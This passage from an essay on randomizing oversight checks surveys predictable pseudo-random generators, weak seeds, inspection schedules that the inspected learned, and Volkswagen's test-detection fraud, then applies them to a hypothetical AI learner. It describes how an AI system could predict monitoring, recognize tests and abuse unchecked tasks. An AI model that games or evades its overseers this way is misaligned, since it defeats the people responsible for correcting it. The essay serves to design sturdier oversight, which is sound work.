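and then repeats. The list contains every number from 0 to 15 once and looks well mixed. But odd and even numbers alternate, the remainders after division by 4 repeat every four steps, and any two numbers eight steps apart differ by exactly 8. In general, if m is a power of two and the sequence visits every number below m, the k-th lowest binary digit repeats every 2ᵏ steps.

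Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next number in such sequences. For each modulus from 2¹⁶ to 2³², they trained a two-layer network on sequences made with 1,024 values of a and 1,024 values of c, then tested it on sequences made with values not used in training. Given enough of a new sequence, the network predicted every further number correctly, even at m = 2³², where a random guess is right once in 4.3 billion tries. The number of outputs it needed grew as about m^0.25, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many.

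The researchers examined a smaller network, trained on m = 2,048, to see how it made its predictions. It found the number that came earlier by the largest power of two positions that fit within the sequence so far. It copied the low digits that had to repeat from that number and used other earlier numbers to work out the high digits. Its accuracy jumped each time the sequence's length reached a new power of two.

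Predicting a sequence with an unfamiliar modulus was harder. A six-layer network trained on 32,768 different moduli could predict sequences with new moduli up to 2¹⁶, although here the researchers counted 60% accuracy as success. Networks with fewer than three layers did badly. In a network that succeeded, one component tracked the largest number seen so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus.

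These networks used far more observations than the task required. In the sequences from the fixed-modulus tests, someone who knows m and the formula can solve for a and c from three outputs, whatever the size of m. The m^0.25 rule describes how one kind of network learns, so an overseer can't treat it as a safe limit on how many outputs a learner may see.

### Permuted generators

A permuted congruential generator runs the same formula but keeps the current number as an internal state and outputs only a scrambled part of it. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses a variant with a 128-bit state by default. At each step, this variant combines the upper and lower halves of the state, rotates the resulting 64 bits by an amount that the state's top few bits determine, and outputs them.

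In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on small versions of this generator, with states of 14 to 22 bits. The largest network had 52 million parameters and was trained on about 4.2 million sequences of 1,280 numbers each. The tests again used values of a and c that were not in the training data.

The networks needed about ½√m earlier outputs to predict the next one with at least 90% accuracy, which is 128 outputs for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state. By the paper's count of the unknown bits, about five outputs contain enough information to determine everything, so at 22 bits the network used about 200 times the minimum.

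Networks also learned from much less information per observation. In one test, a network saw only the highest bit of each number from a linear congruential generator with m = 2¹⁶. By the 256th bit, it predicted the next one with 95% accuracy. There are 2¹⁴ suitable values of a, 2¹⁵ of c and 2¹⁶ starting points, which makes 45 unknown bits, so no learner could be sure of them from fewer than 45 one-bit observations. An overseer's decisions reveal about as little, since the learner sees only whether a check took place. Revealing one bit at a time slows the learner down, but it doesn't make a weak generator safe.

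Keeping the type of generator secret helped only a little. A single network trained on a mixture of permuted and unpermuted variants reached over 90% accuracy on every variant after 512 outputs, while networks trained on one variant each were nearly perfect after 128.

Training became difficult as the state grew. With a 20-bit state, a network trained from scratch had only 4% accuracy at the 640th output when its training budget ran out. The researchers raised this to 97% with a curriculum that started from a network already trained on 18-bit states and at first mixed in 1% of the easier sequences.

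Tao and Barkeshli compare the networks with a brute-force search over every a, c and starting state, which takes about 3.75 × m^2.5 operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for a 22-bit state. By their formulas, running the trained network on one sequence takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations, less than a millionth as many. However, the final stage of training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 90 times as many as one brute-force search. The network therefore saves computation only for a learner that predicts many different sequences.

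### Extrapolating to a 128-bit state

If the ½√m rule held for NumPy's 128-bit state, a network would need 2⁶³ outputs to predict the generator. Producing that many would take 292 years at a billion per second, but other learners need far fewer.

| Learner | Outputs needed from NumPy's default generator |
|---|---|
| Knows the multiplier, unlimited computation | About 4 |
| Knows the multiplier, uses the best attack that Tao and Barkeshli cite | 64 |
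| Transformer, if ½√m still holds | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The first figure is the 255 unknown bits of the state and c divided by the 64 bits in each output. The second comes from a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues, which Tao and Barkeshli describe. The attack takes up to 20,000 hours of processor time, and the learner must know the multiplier and the scrambling method. By Kerckhoffs's principle, an overseer should assume that the learner knows both.

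The third figure is a long extrapolation from five or so state sizes. When the researchers asked for a fixed margin over random guessing instead of 90% accuracy, the exponent was between 0.4 and 0.5, and at 128 bits the estimates from those two values differ by a factor of about 7,000. It is also unclear whether a network could be trained at all, since the curriculum went up two bits at a time and would need another 53 stages to reach 128 bits. On the other hand, a network with a better architecture or training method might find the algebraic shortcut that Bouillaguet's team used, and the square-root rule would then no longer apply. Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers could make progress against cryptographic generators.

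*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2026) proves that a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps can simulate both a linear congruential generator and the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator. This suggests that the obstacle lies in training rather than in what a transformer can compute.

A large internal state does not by itself make a generator unpredictable. The Mersenne Twister has a state of 19,937 bits, but after 624 outputs an observer can predict all the rest without the seed. Each output has 32 bits, so 624 outputs provide 19,968 bits, close to the minimum needed to recover the whole state. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) found that machine learning offers no further advantage. Each new number depends on just three earlier ones through a fixed formula, and a neural network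 can only learn to imitate that formula.

An overseer could end up using the Mersenne Twister without choosing it. According to *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026), PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, includes both the Mersenne Twister and Philox, a generator derived from cryptographic components. Code scanners can flag insecure random functions, but *One RNG to Rule Them All* warns that they generally don't examine the generator behind the noise used for differential privacy. The same kind of noise protects the scores on a hidden test set, and a learner that could predict the noise could subtract it and recover the exact scores.

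### Three small seeds

A strong generator doesn't help if the seed has few plausible values. In each of these cases, far fewer outcomes were possible than it seemed.

| Case | Apparent entropy | Actual entropy | Observations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online poker, 1999 | 226 bits (52! orders of the deck) | 17.6 bits (about 200,000 seeds) | 5 cards |
| *Press Your Luck*, 1984 | 5.8 bits (54 outcomes per spin) | 2.3 bits (5 light patterns) | Months of taped episodes |
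| Debian keys, 2006–2008 | About 112 bits for a 2,048-bit RSA key | 15 bits (32,768 process numbers) | 1 public key |

The poker software came from ASF and ran most online poker games at the time. ASF had published its shuffling method to convince players that it was fair. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999) read it and found that each shuffle began from a 32-bit seed, so at most 4.3 billion orders could occur. The program took the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which left 86.4 million possible seeds. Someone who knew roughly the server's time had to search only about 200,000 of them, which an ordinary PC could do during a hand.

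Five known cards then identified the whole deck. There are about 312 million possible sequences of five cards, so seeing five cards gives 28.2 bits of information, well above the 17.6 bits of uncertainty about the seed. The chance that any wrong seed fits all five cards is about one in 1,600. With a truly random 32-bit seed, around 14 wrong seeds would also have fitted, and a cheat would have needed another card or two.

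The shuffle was also biased. For a deck of three cards, the same method has 27 equally likely paths to six possible orders, and since 27 isn't a multiple of six, some orders must come up more often. Three have probability 5/27 and three have 4/27. This lowers the entropy by less than 0.01 bits, from 2.585 (log₂ 6) to 2.576. A statistical test of many shuffles could eventually have found the bias, but the bias mattered far less than the seed, which removed more than 200 bits.

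Arkin and colleagues favoured publishing a good algorithm so that outsiders could examine it, and did not conclude that ASF should have kept its method secret. They also thought that a 64-bit seed should resist almost any search. That advice is now out of date, because a million computers each trying a billion seeds per second would get through 2⁶⁴ seeds in about five hours.

On the American game show *Press Your Luck*, contestants pressed a button to stop a light that jumped around a board of 18 squares, each of which rotated among three contents. Some squares held a "Whammy", which wiped out the contestant's winnings. Game show historian Adam Nedeff recounts that producer Bill Carruthers asked the network, CBS, for a computer with 12 light patterns. A computer that truly randomized the light would have cost too much. CBS paid for only five patterns, and Carruthers warned that a contestant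 would memorize the board.

Michael Larson, an ice cream truck driver from Ohio, recorded the show every day and found the patterns within a few months. In May 1984 he won $110,237. Two of the squares always paid cash and an extra spin in the second round, so he only had to predict when the light would reach one of them, rather than which of the 54 outcomes he would get. Once he recognized the pattern, the timing had no entropy left.

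CBS then added patterns. Nedeff puts the number added at 20, while TV Insider's *The 10 Biggest Game Show Scandals Ever* gives a new total of 32. Choosing among 32 patterns gives only 5 bits of entropy. The extra patterns made the board more work to memorize, but a contestant with enough tapes could presumably still have done it. CBS could have protected the game better by replacing the original five patterns every few weeks, since Larson needed months to learn them.

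Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had a flaw in its software for generating cryptographic keys. *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (Schneier, 2008) explains that from September 2006, only the process ID varied in the seed. The system assigns a process ID to each running program, and by default the number goes no higher than 32,768. The flaw affected keys for remote logins and website certificates, and there were so few weak keys that Debian could publish blacklists of them.

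An attacker didn't have to watch anything, because owners hand out their public keys. Each weak key looked normal by itself, which helps explain why the flaw lasted until May 2008. Comparing keys would have revealed more. If 32,768 seeds are equally likely, just 213 keys of the same kind have an even chance of including a duplicate. An overseer can test its own seeds the same way, because repeats among a few hundred draws show that a supposedly huge space is small.

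### Slot machines

Some older slot machines leaked their state through ordinary play. In *Wired* in 2017, Brendan Koerner described a group based in St Petersburg that had been beating these machines in casinos abroad. An American casino noticed in 2014, when some of its machines paid out far more than they should have. The group could work out where a machine was in its sequence from about two dozen recorded spins, and a player then timed bets to match.

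If the generator had a 64-bit state, 24 spins would identify it as long as each revealed 2.7 bits, and a row of reels with many symbols can easily reveal more. Koerner traced the group's knowledge to machines that Russian casinos sold off after a ban on most gambling in 2009. So the learner had a copy of the overseer's equipment, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. The casinos had no quick way to change the generator in machines already in use.

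### Dice for election audits

Election officials in Colorado use a short seed safely. Since 2017 the state has run risk-limiting audits, in which officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count and keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. They roll ten-sided dice in public to get a seed of at least 20 digits. To pick each ballot, a program combines the seed with a counter and runs the result through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function.

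Twenty digits carry 20 × 3.32 = 66.4 bits. That would be too few for a hidden seed, because the same million computers could search 10²⁰ possibilities in about 28 hours. But the audit doesn't need to keep the seed secret. The counties submit their records of the count before anyone rolls the dice, so nobody can use the seed to decide which ballots are safe to tamper with. After the roll, the seed is public, and anyone can recompute the sample.

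Slightly biased dice do little harm. If one face of a ten-sided die came up 12% of the time instead of 10%, and officials used that die for all 20 digits of the seed, the seed would still have at least 20 × log₂(1/0.12) ≈ 61 bits of min-entropy.

Rolling dice in public also prevents an official from cheating by picking the seed. If a random sample has a 1% chance of missing every altered ballot, an official who could choose the seed privately would need to try only about 100 seeds to find one that misses them all. The resulting sample would pass any statistical test.

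### Samples that no seed can reach

The statisticians Philip Stark and Kellie Ottoboni (2018), in *Random Sampling: Practice Makes Imperfect*, raise a different objection to short seeds. A generator can't produce more samples than it has starting states. A 32-bit seed allows at most 4.3 billion samples, but there are 10.3 billion ways to choose ten items from 50, so at least 58% of the possible samples can never occur. They recommend that statistical software use cryptographic generators by default, as much for accurate statistics as for security.

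The running example is far more extreme. There are about 2⁴⁶⁸⁴ ways to choose 1,000 tasks from 10,000, and a 20-digit seed can produce only 2⁶⁶ of them. A seed long enough to make every sample possible would take more than 1,400 rolls of a ten-sided die.

Yet the missing samples barely help a learner that has to act before the draw. The seeds form a list of configurations, like the short lists of Lipton and Young, and the same calculation applies if each seed expands into what is effectively an independent random sample. A learner that decides in advance which of the 10,000 tasks to abuse has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible plans, so a list of 10²⁰ samples gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Because the learner's possible totals span 18,000g, it could gain only about 0.0001g on average, even with unlimited computing power. A 32-bit seed would limit its average gain to about 16g, compared with 9,000g for a learner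 that knows the sample.

Timing therefore matters much more here than seed length. If the learner could watch the checks as they happened, that 32-bit seed would last about 32/0.469 = 68 tasks.

Stark and Ottoboni's objection is stronger for a weak generator, such as a linear congruential generator, whose samples aren't spread like independent draws. It also matters more in statistics, where an analyst may rely on every sample having exactly the stated probability.

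### People as random number generators

An overseer without a source of randomness may pick tasks that feel random. People who try to imitate a fair coin switch between heads and tails too often, because long runs don't look random to them. Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold's *Making Sense of Randomness* (1997) puts the typical switching rate at around 60%, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

A sequence that switches 60% of the time still has 0.971 bits of entropy per flip, but an opponent that always bets on a switch is right 60% of the time and wins an average of 0.2 units per round in matching pennies. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger at Bell Labs built a machine that exploited such patterns when it played the game against visitors and colleagues. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%, and luck alone would produce a lead that large less than once in a billion such series. Shannon followed with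 a simpler machine that recorded what its opponent had done the last two times the same situation came up.

The habit would do more harm in the running example. Suppose a human overseer checks a tenth of the tasks but never two in a row. The task after each check is then never checked, so a learner that abuses only those tasks gains about 1,000g over the run and is never penalized.

Practice and high stakes seem to help people randomize. Mark Walker and John Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), found that professional tennis players won about equally often whichever side they served to, as a minimax policy requires, but still switched sides too often. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) found neither unequal success rates nor excessive switching in professional footballers' penalty kicks. These players had years of practice against opponents who exploited any pattern, while an inspector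 who rarely learns of missed abuses doesn't get that practice.

### Language models as random number generators

For *How Random is Random?* (2024), Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg asked language models to generate sequences of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias the researchers tested for, often more strongly than people do, while the older GPT-3.5 came closer to true randomness. Those models are now out of date, but the 2026 tests described earlier found that newer ones still chose some numbers more often than others.

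The software that runs a language model can also make its random choices predictable. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and an ordinary random number generator picks one. If an engineer fixes the generator's seed to make results repeatable, the same prompt can produce the same "random" choice every time. If the software always takes the most likely answer, the choice has no entropy.

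A person's habits take time to learn, but if the overseer uses a model to choose which tasks to check, a learner with access to the same model can study its habits with an observation budget of zero. The learner can give the model the likely prompt a thousand times and count the answers. Suppose the model, when picking one task from each group of ten, picks the seventh 40% of the time and splits the remaining 60% evenly among the others. Each of the other nine tasks then has a 6.7% chance of being checked, and at the running example's payoffs, abusing one of them gains the learner g/3 on average. Abusing all nine in every group gains it an expected 3,000g over 10,000 tasks.

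## Inspection schedules that the inspected learned

Many inspectors and police forces work to a calendar or keep returning to the same places instead of using a random number generator, so the people they inspect can learn the pattern from experience or look it up. Economists have measured how much this weakens enforcement, in two cases by randomizing the schedule.

### Fish vendors who learned from each visit

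Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service on a randomized trial of ways to enforce the ban, reported in *Slippery Fish* (2022). Vendors sell at outdoor markets and travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different neighbourhoods on fixed days of the week. The researchers assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive inspections. In 39 of these, inspectors kept to a consistent schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random. They also varied the frequency, so that inspectors visited 49 of the 83 circuits once a week and the other 34 twice. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

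Inspectors' records couldn't show what vendors did between visits, so the researchers sent mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties who looked like typical customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits, asked for hake even if none was on display, and didn't know which group each market was in. The table shows how each kind of inspection changed the chance that a stall would sell hake in any form, compared with circuits that had no inspections.

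| Inspections | Change, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Predictable | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Once a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |

The difference between unpredictable and predictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Doubling the visits from one to two brought no detectable benefit. The difference between one visit and two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so the trial doesn't prove that fewer visits work better.

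Among other things, vendors learned where and when inspectors came. In the second half of the month, vendors who had met inspectors at several markets on different days cut their hake sales by 9 points more than vendors who had always met them at the same market on the same day. Individual vendors also sold more hake at the markets where they hadn't been inspected. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service, not the researchers, chose which markets to visit.

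The unpredictable schedule needed little randomness. In the paper's example, a circuit trades on four days a week, so choosing one of those days with equal probability for a weekly visit takes 2 bits of entropy per visit.

Vendors also learned how inspectors searched. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August. Inspectors tended to accept this excuse, even though the ban also covered frozen fish. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tricks, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did. In uninspected circuits more than ten kilometres from an inspected one, the shoppers found no hiding or freezing.

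In the researchers' model, extra visits can backfire. Suppose a vendor makes a profit v from selling hake, faces a fine F, and believes an inspector will come with probability q. Selling openly brings v − qF on average. If hiding the fish costs c and avoids a fraction a of fines, selling secretly brings v − q(1 − a)F − c. Each visit raises q, which discourages the vendor, but also teaches the vendor to hide fish better, which raises a.

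Values from the middle of the paper's simulations are v = 1, F = 18 and c = 0.1. A vendor who can only sell openly gives up once q exceeds 1/18, or 5.6%. A vendor who has learned to avoid 70% of fines gives up only when q exceeds 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7%, so inspectors need to come three times as often to have the same effect.

Each visit gives the learner another observation. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain in a summary for the Cato Institute that inspectors can slow this learning by visiting less often. A circuit visited twice a week gets its fourth visit in about two weeks, while one visited once a week gets it in about four weeks, when the ban is almost over. Random dates don't prevent this learning, because the search routine stays the same and every visit reveals a little more of it. The inspectors could have changed the routine by looking in different places or by refusing to accept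 the August story.

The advantage of infrequent visits is also temporary. In the paper's simulation, frequent visits deter fewer sales than infrequent ones only between about the 12th and 24th periods, while vendors are learning to hide fish, and then become more effective again. The trial lasted only a month, and the researchers hadn't specified their tests of learning in advance. Hake sales also fell by 36 points in the control circuits over the same period, so inspections were far from the only influence on vendors.

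### A calendar that anyone could read

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published each year's air-monitoring dates in advance, so polluters did not have to work them out. Many monitors of particulate pollution ran only every sixth day, because technicians had to collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. In 1993 the agency put the annual cost per site at about $21,000 on this schedule and $41,000 for daily monitoring. Keeping the calendar secret would hardly have helped, because a six-day cycle has only six possible starting points, or 2.6 bits of entropy, and anyone who saw a monitor running once could have worked out the rest of its schedule.

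Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and estimated particle levels in ten-kilometre squares from how much sunlight the particles blocked. Between 2001 and 2013, the air around 1,193 of these sites was on average 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

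Weekly habits can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often. Zou also looked for the same gap in places where nobody had a reason to produce one:

- Near monitors that ran every day, the air was no cleaner on the dates in the six-day calendar.
- More than 800 monitors of hazardous pollutants mostly followed the calendar but enforced no legal standard. There was no gap near them either.
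- Near 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared afterwards, although the calendar continued.

After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on the others. This suggests that someone had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

The average gap is small because most places were at little risk of violating the standard on most days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual standard, and there was no gap when pollution had been well below it.

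The penalties fall on states and counties, so Zou examined what local governments did. When they expect bad air, many issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so factories may also have cut emissions on those days. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can shift production between days. Coal-fired power plants can't do this as easily because they often run around the clock. But Zou couldn't tell from the satellite data who cut their emissions.

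At sites that ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. More frequent monitoring therefore seems to have helped here, unlike in Chile. One likely reason is that polluters already had the whole calendar, so extra monitoring days gave them no new information but made it more expensive to cut pollution on every monitored day. However, the EPA didn't assign schedules at random, and Zou did find a response at third-day sites far from any daily monitor.

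A random schedule would have been hard to keep secret. Technicians need notice to prepare the filters, and the monitors are run by the same state and local governments that the standard is meant to discipline. Those governments would know each randomly chosen day in advance. Zou doubts that even a random list fixed at the start of the year would stay hidden from local polluters.

Continuous monitoring removes the need to choose dates, but it doesn't help if the learner can switch the monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run continuously. Federal rules typically let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its readings. In 14 metropolitan areas, Mu, Rubin and Zou found clusters of monitors that tended to stop recording when the local government had warned of high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City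 recorded a third less often on those days. EPA officials suggested that agencies might be doing maintenance before the pollution arrived, but Mu, Rubin and Zou note that this would also have made the monitors miss the peaks.

### Drivers who changed roads

Drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had to learn for themselves where the police checkpoints were. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) describe a trial they ran with Nina Singh of the Rajasthan Police, which covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Each station's chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations held every checkpoint on the best road, on the same day each week where possible. Others rotated checkpoints at random among all three roads, and a control group held none. The researchers also randomized whether a station held one,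 two or three checkpoints a week.

Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 29% and night-time deaths by 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but the text gives those figures for both kinds combined.) The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. As in Chile, the better policy used little randomness, since choosing evenly among three roads takes only 1.58 bits per checkpoint.

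If drivers hadn't reacted to the checkpoints, police would always have caught the most drunk drivers on the best road. They did so only in the first two weeks, and only at stations with one checkpoint a week. Over the whole campaign, stations that held more frequent checkpoints on the same road caught fewer drunk drivers per night, while the catch at rotating checkpoints didn't fall. This is what would happen if drivers had moved to roads they thought were safe.

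But some drivers seem to have become more cautious everywhere. At the end of the campaign, police held one more checkpoint in each area, on the second-best road. They caught significantly fewer drunk drivers than in control areas, even at stations that had never checked that road before. Duflo and colleagues suggest that drivers who met police on one road expected them on others too. Drivers also took a while to learn that the campaign had ended. The researchers estimate that drunk driving would have taken about 91 days to return to its old level.

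The trial has several weaknesses. Police skipped many of the planned checkpoints, and only 109 stations held the final one. The accident records don't show whether alcohol was involved. Daytime accidents rose in the areas with rotating checkpoints, possibly because some people started drinking earlier. The trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017), dates from nearly six years after the fieldwork, so the researchers couldn't have used it to commit to an analysis in advance.

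### Nursing homes that knew when they were safe

Inspectors of US nursing homes arrive unannounced, but their timing is easy to guess because the law requires them to visit each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about a third of the latest inspections were predictable. It counted an inspection as predictable if it took place within 15 days of the anniversary of the last one or in the final month before the legal deadline. GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* warned that this let homes conceal problems.

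Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used daily payroll records and patient data to measure whether homes took advantage, which the audit had not done. Their index of effort combined staffing levels with two measures of care, the use of physical restraints and of antipsychotic drugs. In their data, 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. The chance of an inspection in any given week was close to zero until about week 35 and then rose to around 10%.

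Homes put in more effort when an inspection was more likely. Effort stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to confirm that the home had fixed its problems. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern.

Differences in how healthy patients were at admission are also unlikely to explain the pattern. The researchers predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before or at admission, such as age and diagnosis, and the predictions stayed flat over the whole inspection cycle. Effort also started rising sooner in states with shorter cycles.

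The first few percentage points of inspection risk raised effort a lot, and further increases added less. Concentrating the risk in a few months therefore produces less effort than spreading the same risk evenly over the year. For illustration, suppose effort equaled the square root of the weekly risk in per cent. A constant risk of 2% would produce an effort of √2, or about 1.41. A risk of zero for half the year and 4% for the other half would produce an average effort of only (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

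Gandhi and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and used it to compare schedules with the same number of inspections. They estimate that the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year.

| Timing | Lives saved, compared with now | Regulator's information about quality, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly regular | 12.9% fewer | Less than 1% more |
| Completely unpredictable | 10% more | 2.7% less |

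Unpredictable timing would save about 89 more lives a year, as many as adding roughly 1,550 inspections to the current schedule. Each extra inspection would also save 50% more lives if its timing were unpredictable. These figures come from a simulation, not a trial of random inspection dates.

A fully unpredictable schedule would give every home the same chance of an inspection each week, about 1 in 52. This takes 0.137 bits of entropy a week, or about 7 bits a year. But 28% of the gaps between inspections would then be longer than 15 months, so regulators would have out-of-date information about some homes and often break the current law.

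### Engines that recognized the test

Random dates can't protect a test that the learner can recognize as it starts. In the standard US emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds for about half an hour. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to track steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Nobody steers a car on rollers, even though its wheels are turning. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice to the company.

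Volkswagen had learned the form of the test rather than its date, so the EPA could have picked cars and dates completely at random without catching the fraud. Volkswagen's engineers didn't need to observe any tests to learn the procedure, since regulators had published it.

A simpler version of the problem had come up 20 years earlier. In 1995 General Motors agreed to a settlement of about $45 million over Cadillacs whose engines polluted more with the air conditioning on than with it off, as it was during the standard test.

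In Volkswagen's case, Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University produced the crucial evidence in 2014. They fitted portable equipment to diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also test cars under other driving conditions, and the European Union began requiring road tests in 2017.

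Road tests vary more than laboratory tests, but their main advantage is that they resemble ordinary driving. A regulator could have written a million different laboratory tests, which would carry 20 bits of entropy, and a car's software could still have detected every one of them from the motionless steering wheel. The entropy of a set of tests measures how hard it is to tell them apart. An overseer also needs tests that the learner can't distinguish from ordinary use, and the same applies to AI models that recognize when someone is testing them.

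### When concentrated or announced checks do better

All of these cases favour unpredictable checks, or at least show what predictable ones can miss. But an overseer with too few checks can do better by concentrating them and announcing where they will be, as Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). If police secretly spread a few patrols over a large road network, the chance of a fine may be so low that everyone speeds everywhere. Announcing which roads they will patrol at least makes drivers slow down on those.

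In the running example, the overseer has to check a tenth of tasks to make abuse unprofitable. Suppose it can check only 500 of 10,000 tasks. The table compares three plans, assuming that the learner behaves well when it has nothing to gain from abuse.

| Plan | Tasks abused | Abuses the overseer misses | Learner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 5% of all tasks at random | 10,000 | 9,500 | 5,000g |
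| Name 5,000 tasks and check 10% of them at random | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000g |
| Name the exact 500 tasks to be checked | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500g |

Naming a group and checking at random within it nearly halves the number of abuses the overseer misses. The overseer still needs about 2,345 random bits to choose which of the group's 5,000 tasks to check. Naming the exact tasks deters less abuse, because each check then protects one task instead of ten.

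The learner gains 5,000g under either of the first two plans, so in a zero-sum game the overseer would have no reason to prefer either. Concentrating the checks helps only if the overseer cares more about preventing abuse than about collecting penalties, and only when checks are scarce. With 1,000 checks, the overseer can deter abuse of all 10,000 tasks, so narrowing the group would only leave some of them unprotected.

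Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams. If students don't know what an exam will cover, those who find the subject easy will study all of it, but those who find it very hard may give up. Telling the struggling students some of the topics in advance can lead them to learn more.

Some people are easier to deter than others, and *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) examines how police should divide their checks among them. If each extra check deters more people than the last, police should split otherwise similar drivers into two groups, check one heavily and the other lightly, and tell everyone which is which. They can choose the groups arbitrarily, for example by picking the roads for a crackdown at random, as long as drivers find out before they set off. If each extra check deters fewer people than the last, police should check everyone at the same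 rate.

The theory matched Belgian data on announced speed checks. An earlier draft of the Rajasthan paper, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2013), cites these data as a sign of increasing returns. The nursing homes showed diminishing returns, since each increase in inspection risk added less effort than the one before. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model of the fish markets covers both cases. Inspectors with enough capacity to deter sales at two markets do best in the long run by visiting both equally often; otherwise, they do better to target one.

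Concentrated checks can also work for a while because people haven't noticed them yet. Duflo and colleagues used their data to estimate what drivers believed and then simulated other campaigns. For drivers who had hardly ever seen a checkpoint, the best campaign was longer than the real one and put 35% of its checkpoints on the favourite road, close to an even split among three roads. If police ran such campaigns regularly and drivers knew what to expect, the best campaign lasted only 21 days and put 75% of its checkpoints on the favourite road. In the simulations, announcing the start had a moderate effect on inexperienced drivers, but it ended drunk driving among drivers with accurate expectations, both during the campaign and afterwards. These results depend on the model, because the police never tried an announcement.

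### When inspections should be periodic

In a model by Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2020), inspections both motivate a firm and reveal its quality. If the overseer mainly wants up-to-date information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because random timing leaves some long gaps and wastes some inspections on firms it has just checked. Random inspections are better when the main problem is getting the firm to make an effort.

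Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle found a different condition in *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (2023). In their model, an agent works on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and the overseer fires the agent if an inspection reveals slacking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns.

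The reason is that slacking changes how long the project is likely to last. Suppose slacking adds a 5% chance of a breakdown each week. An agent who slacks for 50 weeks has only about an 8% chance of avoiding these extra breakdowns, so an inspection 50 weeks away is a weak threat. Deterring the agent requires some chance of an inspection soon. If slacking only delays a breakthrough, the project lasts longer and the agent is more likely to still be there when the inspection comes. A fixed date is then a strong enough threat, and the overseer avoids inspecting twice in quick succession. Preventing a serious accident or a data leak is closer to the breakdown case, where random timing is better.

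## How much an AI system can observe, and the entropy that implies

Fish vendors in Chile met an inspector once or twice a week. An AI system can gather evidence much faster and in more ways. It can notice checks during a task, keep notes between tasks, pool findings with copies of itself, and learn from published descriptions of its tests. Training can also adapt a system to a check it never noticed.

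### Channels and observation budgets

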